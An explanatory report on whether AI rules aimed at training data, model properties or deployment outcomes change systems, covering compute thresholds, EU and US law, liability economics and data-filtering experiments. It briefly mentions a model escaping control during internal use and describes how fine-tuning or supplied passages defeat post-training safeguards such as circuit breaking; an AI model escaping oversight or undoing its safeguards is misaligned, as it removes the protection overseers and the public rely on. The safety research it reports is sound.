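# Regulating AI through training data, model properties or deployment outcomes: what the evidence shows

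## The three targets of AI regulation and how to tell whether a rule changed a system

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at several points in a system's life. A data rule is a legal duty about the material a developer uses to train a system, such as a duty under privacy or copyright law. A model rule is a duty that depends on a property of the trained model, such as the amount of computation used to train it or its result on a test. An outcome rule applies to the system's use, its outputs or the harm it causes.

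Legislators have worked on all three targets. In the United States alone, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the legal primer *Mapping AI Policy*. These counts don't show whether the laws changed any AI systems. A company can respond to a new law by writing a document and leaving its product unchanged, by retraining the product, or by withdrawing it from some countries. Telling these responses apart requires some knowledge of how developers make models and what each law demands.

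### How developers make a model and put it to use

The developer of a large language model starts by collecting text, much of it with crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pre-training, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer doesn't have to specify any task beyond prediction. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main difference from older systems, which engineers built for one job, such as scoring loan applications.

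The developer then post-trains the model, using example answers and feedback to make it useful and often training it to refuse dangerous requests. Tests come next, including capability evaluations, which check whether the model can do something hazardous, such as help with a biological weapon. Release takes two main forms. A company can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, and still add filters or cut users off. Alternatively, it can publish the parameters for download, after which it has little control over the copies. Other firms then adapt the model, and as Wang and colleagues point out, they can do so without knowing how the original developer built it.

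Data rules apply mostly at the start of this sequence, model rules between training and release, and outcome rules from release onwards. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, observe that a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but learns test results only after development and the effect on society only after release. If a law imposed duties about training data once a model had ten million users, those duties would apply long after the developer had finished collecting the data.

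### Data rules: privacy and copyright

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a name on a public web page. A company that trains on such information needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests. It must use only the data it needs and respond when people exercise their rights to have their data corrected or erased. The GDPR predates today's language models, and the EU's newer AI law leaves it largely intact. American privacy law is patchier. *Mapping AI Policy* recounts that the face-recognition company Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs from the web, agreed to a $50 million settlement after a suit under an Illinois biometrics statute and other states' privacy laws.

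The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. For works published online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Many websites use robots.txt for this, a plain text file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) to adopt a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of its training data. California's AB 2013 also requires developers to describe their training data publicly. The United States has no similar statutory opt-out, and courts there decide case by case whether training is fair use.

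Outsiders have trouble checking compliance with any of this. Bommasani and colleagues note that people outside the company may have no way to observe even the size of a training set, let alone its contents.

### Model rules: thresholds and the arithmetic of compute

Most model rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply. Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models and so may pose "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training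 Compute Thresholds*).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both became law in late 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Mapping AI Policy* describes their duties as largely similar. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties if they do not.

A rough formula gives the training compute of an ordinary language model:

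compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 operations. Training also needs a pass backwards through the network, to work out how each parameter should change, and that pass costs about twice as much, another 4. (Some models send each token through only part of the network. For those, the relevant number is the parameters active for each token.)

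Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the dimensions of one of Meta's Llama 3 models:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That falls below the EU line. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, and the same 15 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU line and well below the American one. The smaller model would cross 10^25 if trained on about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger would need about 41 trillion to reach 10^26.

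A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the training run. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% of their peak for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models covers how to calculate compute, and companies may use either method, according to *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP. The guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all. A model with one billion parameters reaches that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a specialised model,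 such as one for weather forecasting, falls outside the definition even above 10^23 FLOP.

The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also cite industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20 percent of the total budget. If pre-training used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24 at the low end and 1.06 × 10^25 at the high end, so the same model could fall on either side of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

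Compute is a proxy for danger, and how well it tracks danger is disputed, so the AI Act gives the Commission some discretion to classify a model on other grounds, including benchmark results, the size of the data set and the number of registered business users. Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties for the developer, which may still train and sell a model at 10^26 FLOP if it carries them out. By contrast, American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and a product above that limit is unlawful.

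### Outcome rules: liability, sector law and duties about outputs

The oldest outcome rules are not specific to AI. Under negligence law, an injured person can recover damages by proving that a company's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so the claimant does not always have to prove carelessness. Under sector laws, an employer that unlawfully rejects applicants because of their race is liable whether a manager or a program made the selection.

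Newer statutes address particular uses and outputs. The AI Act classifies certain uses as high-risk, including scoring exams, sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness. It also requires transparency about AI-generated content. The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after being notified.

Outcome rules can apply before harm occurs (ex ante) as well as after it (ex post). The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on how a system is used, but the provider has to meet most of them before anyone uses it. Under liability rules, a court awards damages after the harm, but as *Mapping AI Policy* notes, the prospect of paying them gives companies a reason to prevent it.

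### Laws that mix targets, and a proposal to regulate the company

Few large statutes fit one category. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices. The ban on untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build face-recognition databases is a rule about data, and the ban on social scoring is a rule about use. The Act also contains the compute threshold.

The ninth ban is the most instructive because it can affect every stage of building a system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it to cover systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it markets a system intended for that purpose, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Examples of safeguards in the recitals,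 the explanatory part of the law, include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and restricting its use. The ban therefore concerns an output, but a provider may comply by changing the data, the model or the conditions of access. The recitals add that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that law for the most advanced AI should instead target large developers as companies, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research or on computing power. They reason that a modern system's capabilities also come from the software around the model and the computation it uses while answering, neither of which a training threshold measures. A company-wide regime could also cover risks that belong to no single model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or sabotage by an insider.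 They would keep some rules on models and uses in a supporting role. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of triggers based on ordinary company characteristics like headcount, since a small firm can build an influential model (their example is China's DeepSeek) and a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. This objection is weaker against a trigger based on AI spending, although a developer that trains cheaply could still fall below the threshold. SB 53 already applies part of this idea by reserving its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

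### What is in force in December 2026

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates for the Act as amended. The revised Product Liability Directive is a separate law.

| Date | What begins to apply in the EU | Main kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans, including face-database scraping | Outcome, some data |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Data and model |
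| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; transparency rules | Data, model and outcome |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems generating intimate images without consent or child abuse material | Outcome |
| 9 December 2026 | Revised Product Liability Directive | Outcome |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses | Outcome |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Outcome |

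The Commission has held enforcement powers over the most advanced models for four months. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists them. The Commission can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against risk, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies as its first tool and keeps the formal powers in reserve. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents and on what they had changed in response.

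The high-risk duties for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, traces part of the delay to Europe's standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the required standards by October 2026. Any effect these duties have had on systems so far would have to come from companies preparing early.

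In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and causation in claims over AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it later that year. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI systems, as a product and lets people claim for death, injury, property damage and some loss of data caused by a defective product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in difficult technical cases. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so there are no judgments under it yet.

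### Five levels of change

Suppose a law orders the maker of a health chatbot to prevent dangerous advice about medicine doses. The company publishes a dosing policy, hires a pharmacist to approve each update, and bars users under 16. It also retrains the model, and the share of test questions that get dangerous answers falls from 12% to 2%. Hospitals then see fewer overdoses among the chatbot's users. These are changes at five levels: documents, company procedures, who can use the system, what the system can do or outputs, and harm to people.

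A change at one level need not produce a change at the next. The pharmacist might approve everything. The teenagers might move to another chatbot with worse answers, so that access changes but harm does not fall. When a required document or procedure exists but access, abilities, outputs and harm all stay the same, that is paper compliance. Within the fourth level, ability and output can also change independently. A filter can block dangerous answers from a model that is still able to produce them. This is tolerable while the company runs the model on its own servers, but much less so once anyone can download the model and run it without the filter.

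Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose models, is a good example of a rule at the second level. Providers must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people money, staff, information and computing resources, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. A provider could do all this and release the same model on the same day, or the new risk owner could delay the release or insist on a stronger safeguard, and the organisation chart would look the same in either case.

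The kind of evidence therefore matters as much as the level. A company's announcement that it has made its chatbot safer shows what it wants the public to believe, and often omits the test, the sample and the version of the model. A document filed under a legal duty is somewhat better because it has a date, a regulator can compare it with later conduct, and a false statement may bring a penalty, but it is still the company's own account. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations and asks for the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

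A measured output is stronger evidence because others can repeat the measurement. Outsiders can ask the chatbot the same 100 questions before and after the law and publish both sets of answers, though they may have missed the questions that matter, or the company may have trained the model on the test. Even a sound measurement doesn't establish what caused a change. If dangerous answers fell from 12 in 100 to 2, but a similar chatbot that the law didn't cover went from 12 to 3 over the same months, most of the improvement would probably have happened without the law. The second chatbot provides an estimate of this counterfactual, and the law's estimated effect is about one of the ten percentage points.

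## What economic and legal theory predicts

A government can tell firms how to be careful or leave victims to sue if they are harmed. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), the standard economic analysis of this choice, compares the two approaches on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

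Liability is an outcome rule. Under safety regulation, the government sets the care a firm must take before any accident. Most data and model rules are safety regulation, as are outcome rules that apply in advance.

### Shavell's four factors

A firm usually knows its own product better than a regulator does. Liability makes use of this knowledge, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to avoid it. A regulator who cannot see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them. AI developers know far more about their products than regulators do, since they hold the training data and the unpublished test results. But the government sometimes knows more about a risk. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) considers a case in which only the regulator knows one component of the risk. Firms that underestimate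 that component take too little care, even if they would have to pay in full for the harm. An agency with classified information about biological weapons could similarly know about a risk that an AI company underestimates.

Liability also works badly against a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, any further harm costs it nothing. Even a large firm can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough. Character.AI, a chatbot company that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, declared bankruptcy, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026).

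Victims may never sue, either because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because each lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Shavell had health and environmental risks in mind, but the same problem arises with a hiring program that slightly lowers the chances of 100,000 applicants, most of whom would never learn that it had affected them.

Liability is often cheaper to administer than regulation. Regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts look into negligence only after harm (Shavell 2012, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*). If 1,000 firms use a risky program and ten of them cause accidents, regulators have to inspect 1,000 firms, while courts hear ten cases. For the most advanced AI models, there may be fewer companies to inspect than cases to hear, since a handful of companies make them and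 one model could lead to thousands of claims.

Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation. AI poses both kinds of risk, which is one reason the theory does not support a single approach to it.

### A worked example

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses the level of care that minimises its own expected cost:

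cost of care + (chance of harm × chance of a suit × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets)

Society's cost is the cost of care plus the chance of harm multiplied by the full harm. Suppose an AI system could cause $200 million of harm, and its developer can choose no safeguards, basic ones or full ones. The figures are invented, and all amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Safeguards | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Society's total cost | Firm with 50 in assets, suit certain | Same firm, 30% chance of a suit |
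|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 20 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Basic | 1 | 4% | 9 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Full | 4 | 1% | 6 | 4.5 | 4.15 |

Society does best with full safeguards, which have a total cost of 4 + (1% × 200) = 6, compared with 1 + (4% × 200) = 9 for basic safeguards and 10% × 200 = 20 for none.

The firm can lose at most the 50 million it has. If victims are certain to sue after an accident, the firm's expected cost is 4 + (1% × 50) = 4.5 million with full safeguards, 1 + (4% × 50) = 3 million with basic ones and 10% × 50 = 5 million with none, so it picks basic ones. If victims sue only 30% of the time, the firm expects to pay 15 million after an accident instead of 50 million. Its expected cost is then 1 + (4% × 15) = 1.6 million with basic safeguards and 10% × 15 = 1.5 million with none, so it picks none.

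Moving from no safeguards to basic ones costs 1 million and cuts the chance of harm by six percentage points, so it pays only if the firm expects to lose more than 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 17 million, after an accident. Moving from basic to full safeguards costs another 3 million and cuts the chance by three more points, so the expected loss has to exceed 100 million. With a 30% chance of a suit, even the richest firm expects to lose only 60 million and stops at basic safeguards. Courts could correct for this by multiplying the damages, but that has no effect on a firm that has already run out of money.

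A regulator could order full safeguards, but firms differ in how much harm they could cause. A second firm might have the same safeguards available at the same prices, but a system that could cause only $20 million of harm. Basic safeguards at this firm would cost society the least, at $1.8 million, compared with $2 million for none and $4.2 million for full. A regulator who cannot tell the two firms apart must set one standard for both. Full safeguards would cost a total of $10.2 million (6 + 4.2), and basic ones $10.8 million (9 + 1.8). Full safeguards are therefore the better single standard, although they waste $2.4 million at the low-risk firm.

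Now suppose both firms can pay in full and victims sue after 60% of accidents. The high-risk firm expects to lose 120 million after an accident and installs full safeguards without being required to. The low-risk firm expects to lose 12 million and installs none. Liability alone costs society 6 + 2 = 8. If the regulator also requires basic safeguards from everyone, the total falls to 6 + 1.8 = 7.8, the lowest possible. This is Shavell's case for combining liability with regulation. The legal minimum can be lower than it would be without liability, because liability leads riskier firms to exceed it. But if the high-risk firm has only 50 million in assets, its expected loss is 30 million and it installs only basic safeguards. The regulator then does better to require full safeguards from both firms, and liability adds nothing.

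In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990), Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson also conclude that regulation and liability can be complements as well as substitutes. Firms cannot be sure what a court will count as negligent, so some will take too little care and others will spend too much on it. A regulatory minimum rules out the lowest levels of care, and liability still gives firms a reason to exceed that minimum. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009), Schwartzstein and Shleifer put more weight on the firms that overspend or never start an activity. They argue that when courts make errors, the unpredictability discourages useful innovation, and that complying with a safety standard should sometimes reduce a firm's penalties or replace liability. Both arguments fit AI well, since courts have had little chance to say what reasonable care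 means for a language model.

### Rules about techniques, processes and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, distinguishes rules that prescribe a technique, a management process or a result. A food-safety law might require a dairy to heat milk to a set temperature (technique), to write and follow a plan for finding hazards in its plant (process), or to keep bacteria in the finished milk below a limit (result).

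Rules on data, models and outcomes can each take all three of these forms, though some of the combinations below are hypothetical.

| | Data rule | Model rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Do not scrape faces from the web | Train the model to refuse certain requests (hypothetical) | Label AI-generated images |
| Process | Adopt a policy on copyright opt-outs | Assess risks and publish a safety framework | Run a risk-management system for a hiring tool |
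| Result | Use data that represent the people affected | Do not release a model that fails a set test (hypothetical) | Do not discriminate; pay for harm caused |

Compute thresholds don't appear in the table because they only determine which developers have duties, and most of those duties are about process. Disclosure duties, such as publishing a summary of training data, fit the scheme poorly because they work only if someone reads the disclosure and can act on it.

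Technique rules work when the regulator knows a method that suits nearly every firm. They fail when firms differ a lot, when the technology changes, or when a firm can get the same result another way. The last problem is a particular danger for data rules. If a law forbids a lender to use race as an input, for example, a model may infer much of the same information from postcodes and shopping habits.

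Rules that target results let firms choose their methods, so they cope better with change, but they require a result that someone can measure. A regulator can count how often a chatbot produces a forbidden kind of image, but not how many pandemics a model's refusals have prevented. Harm of that kind becomes measurable only after the rule has failed to prevent it.

Coglianese and Lazer saw process rules as the option for cases where firms vary too much for regulators to prescribe a technique and results are too hard to measure. That describes advanced AI fairly well, and it helps to explain why legislators keep choosing process rules. But the same conditions make it hard for an outsider to judge whether a firm's process is any good. A firm whose interests align with the public's will use the process to find problems, while another firm can write and file the plan (paper compliance) and carry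 on as before.

### Testing the trained model before anyone uses it

An algorithm such as a lending model exists in full once training ends, so regulators can run it on test cases before it is used on real customers. They have no equivalent test for a loan officer, because nobody can fully write down how that person will treat next year's applicants. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) gives two arguments for setting rules at this stage, after training and before deployment. Such rules can respond to what the developer built, which rules about inputs can't, and they don't punish the developer for bad luck, as penalties for bad results can.

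They illustrate this with a lender that can use a risky rule, which gives credit to many people, or a conservative one. Three times in four, the lender's training data indicate a two-thirds chance of good economic times. Otherwise, they show that a downturn is certain. The lender always earns more from the risky rule. The regulator also prefers the risky rule when good times are likely, but wants conservative lending when a downturn is certain.

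Without regulation, the lender always takes the risk, and the regulator's average score is 2 on the paper's scale. Forbidding the lender to use the hint changes nothing. A heavy penalty after every bad result makes the lender always lend conservatively, which leaves the score at 2 and cuts the lender's average profit from 4 to 2.5. If the regulator inspects the model before deployment and requires the right rule for the hint, the lender's average profit is 3.75 and the score rises to 2.75 minus the cost of inspecting, so inspection is worthwhile if it costs no more than 0.75.

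The regulator can also examine the trained model only after a bad result. The threat of inspection is enough to make this lender comply, and the expected cost of inspection drops to a quarter. The saving comes from checking compliance later than the stage the rule governs, but this means some harm has to occur before the check.

The result in this example depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that a lighter penalty, just enough to wipe out the profit, would lead the lender to make the regulator's preferred choice in both cases without inspection. They respond that regulators can't count on finding the right penalty. If good times were still possible after the hint of bad times, a lender with limited assets might gamble anyway.

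This argument may not carry over from a lending model to a general-purpose one. A regulator can rarely understand a complex model completely, so it has to rely on a simplified description, such as the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. That description has to show the differences the regulator cares about. If the risky and conservative lending rules agree about most applicants, a summary of average behaviour could make them look the same, and the inspection would be worthless. Similarly, a chatbot's average safety score could hide one dangerous ability. A general-purpose model is also harder to inspect because it will do jobs that nobody has listed, whereas the lender's inspector knows that the model will decide on loans.

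Gillis and colleagues accept that data rules make sense when inspecting models is very expensive, or when the objection is to the input itself. A person may reasonably object to a company using their medical records even if the resulting model harms nobody.

### The dispute over where to regulate AI

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, want liability to be the main mechanism. They wrote while the AI Act was still under negotiation, and much of their paper attacks the draft's demand for training data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Nobody can tell whether a data set is free of errors, they argue, without a good idea of the truth to compare it with, and a data set that was accurate last year goes stale as the world changes. They are equally sceptical of human oversight, since a person can check only a sample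 of a system's outputs and may miss the rare disastrous one. (The final Act softened the data duty, asking for data free of errors "to the best extent possible".)

They argue that liability would improve the data without a regulator having to define good data. A firm that could be liable for a breach of law needs to know what went into its system and how to retrain it. They would divide responsibility between the developer and the company deploying the system according to where the harm came from. Liability is an outcome rule, but they expect it to work by changing data and models.

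The best objection to relying on liability, illustrated by the worked example above, is that a firm with few assets, or one that victims rarely sue, has little reason to retrain its model. Supporters of liability can answer that lawmakers can change both conditions by requiring insurance and making companies disclose evidence to claimants. These measures help with harms that courts can trace and insurers can price, but much less with a catastrophe too large for any company or insurer to cover.

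In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects to both liability and product rules. Leicht argues that they count only harms, so a developer whose system tutors a million children gets no credit for that when the same general abilities help a criminal. Leicht also argues that AI agents are becoming too autonomous for developers to predict their actions in detail, so strict liability, which applies even to a firm that took reasonable care, might stop deployment without making anything safer. Product rules also miss two of the gravest dangers, in Leicht's view: a company that releases an unsafe model because it is desperate to win a race, and a model that escapes control while only the company's own staff are using it.

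Leicht would move policy towards inputs, which here include training data, the companies that build models, the computing power they use and the question of who controls the finished systems. The approach therefore overlaps with Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers as companies. Leicht openly accepts that it would allow "some preventable near-future harms", including scams.

An economist would respond to the complaint about uncounted benefits by saying that customers already pay the developer for them, so a developer that also pays for harm has reason to weigh both. This reply is weaker when much of the benefit reaches people who pay nothing, as with a scientific discovery that others can copy. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue for limiting liability because of this gap between private and social returns. Leicht's point about models in internal use is harder to answer, because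 a rule that applies only from release cannot prevent an accident before then.

*Mapping AI Policy*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, makes the main objection to moving policy towards inputs, which is that a rule tends to be blunter the earlier it applies in the chain from chips to users. Someone controlling chips or data can't tell whether the eventual model will write phishing emails or honest advertisements. Detailed knowledge of virology can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. A company running an application knows more about its users and can forbid one use while allowing others. By this account, early rules suit harms that are easy to recognise without context, such as child sexual abuse material, and later rules suit harms that depend on context, such as misleading political content.

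However, a precise rule is of little use if nobody can enforce it. Later rules require someone to monitor many uses, and a court can't do much about an anonymous user or a foreign criminal group. Chips and large data centres, by contrast, are few and easy to find. The primer acknowledges this and recommends controls on computing power mainly where ordinary enforcement can't reach. It also notes that a data rule may fail on enforcement as well as precision, because a developer can buy data from an offshore broker or scrape it from another jurisdiction.

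These positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Kretschmer and colleagues mostly address harms with an identifiable victim, while Leicht mostly addresses harms without one. If a chatbot libels someone, there is a claimant, a defendant and damages that the defendant can afford. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, the developer's superior knowledge is the only one of Shavell's conditions for favouring liability that still holds.

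### Predictions that evidence can test

1. Liability should change AI products most where the company has substantial assets and the victims are easy to identify. It should do little about harms spread thinly over many people. If poorly funded companies retrain their models after lawsuits as readily as rich ones do, the judgment-proof problem matters less than Shavell's model implies.

2. Process duties should produce documents reliably, and change a system's outputs only where somebody can judge the quality of the work and impose a cost for doing it badly. Finding that outputs improved just as much under duties that nobody checked would count against this.

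3. Data rules should work best when the use of the data is itself the injury, as in privacy and copyright. They should remove an ability from a model only if the model cannot learn it from other material. Controlled experiments can test this directly, by training similar models with and without a category of data.

4. Tests between training and release should alter a release only when they measure the ability in dispute and someone has both the power and the willingness to hold the model back. A threshold without such a test should mostly change which companies file reports.

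## Controlled experiments: does changing the training data change the model?

Researchers can train one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with some category removed, to test whether a data rule would remove an ability. Any difference between the models beyond chance comes from the missing text. Real companies' records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a developer changes its data, methods and computing budget together from one model to the next.

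Most of these paired models are small because training is expensive. No law required any of the removals, so the experiments test what a data rule could do if companies obeyed it.

### Removing text about dual-use biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a language model from learning dual-use biology, knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as what makes a virus spread more easily. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were ordinary web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material.

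Their filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched the whole training set for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents and separated threat-related biology from ordinary biology. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

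The team tested a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter discarded every document the word search had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

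O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that are related to dangerous ones. This is a proxy, and they did not test whether the models could help anybody make a weapon. The test is also easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

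In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. With ordinary multiple choice, they also did worse than the unfiltered model, but by a smaller margin. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards developers can add after training. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material without changing the original training data.

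| Test | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Lowers the score | Lowers it further |
| Answers rated one at a time | Score falls to chance | Slightly weaker than filtering |
| Further training on biology text | Holds over ten times longer | Fails early |
| Further training on Wikipedia articles | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Prompt includes a passage with the answer | Fails | Holds |
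| Further biology training plus the passage | Fails | Fails |

The Wikipedia result may matter most in practice, because a law firm that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could accidentally destroy a circuit breaker. The filtered models' biology scores, by contrast, did not change.

Filtering's main weakness is that a model lacking certain facts can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. The team responds that a person able to find the right passage could read it without a model. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but less so if the model can find and combine twenty passages that the user would not understand. The weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since the company could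 connect a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only.

The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, on the theory that a model that had learned wrong answers would be harder to correct. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Finer filters, larger models and proteins

A document filter can discard a whole page because of one paragraph, or keep an unwanted paragraph because the rest of the page is about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, labelled individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show a dangerous skill, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, a closely related subject. In one version, they left the medical tokens in the input but did not train the model to predict them. In the other,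 they replaced the tokens with a blank placeholder.

Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical ability, models lost less of their ability in biology when tokens were filtered from the training data than when whole documents were. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in the subjects they wanted to keep.

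Filtering may leave a model knowing too little about a subject to recognise requests it ought to refuse. In earlier experiments, removing toxic language from the training data sometimes made models harder to train to behave well. But when Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content, the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation, which is that precise facts come from a small number of documents that a filter can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular document. If they are right, a data rule against weapons knowledge is much more likely to work than one against "harmful content" in general.

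*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on protein language models. These models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Biologists use them for research, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers already filter training data for this reason. Evo 2, for example, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

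The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. As in the earlier studies, filtering was selective and had more effect on larger models. Scaling from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions about viral mutations by 0.196 (on a correlation scale that runs to 1) without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. Predictions for non-viral proteins improved equally in both cases.

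The loss in performance was uneven across virus families, though. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it. For the family that includes influenza, filtering made almost no difference to the mutation predictions. A regulator who saw only the average for all viruses might believe that filtering had weakened the model's predictions for influenza.

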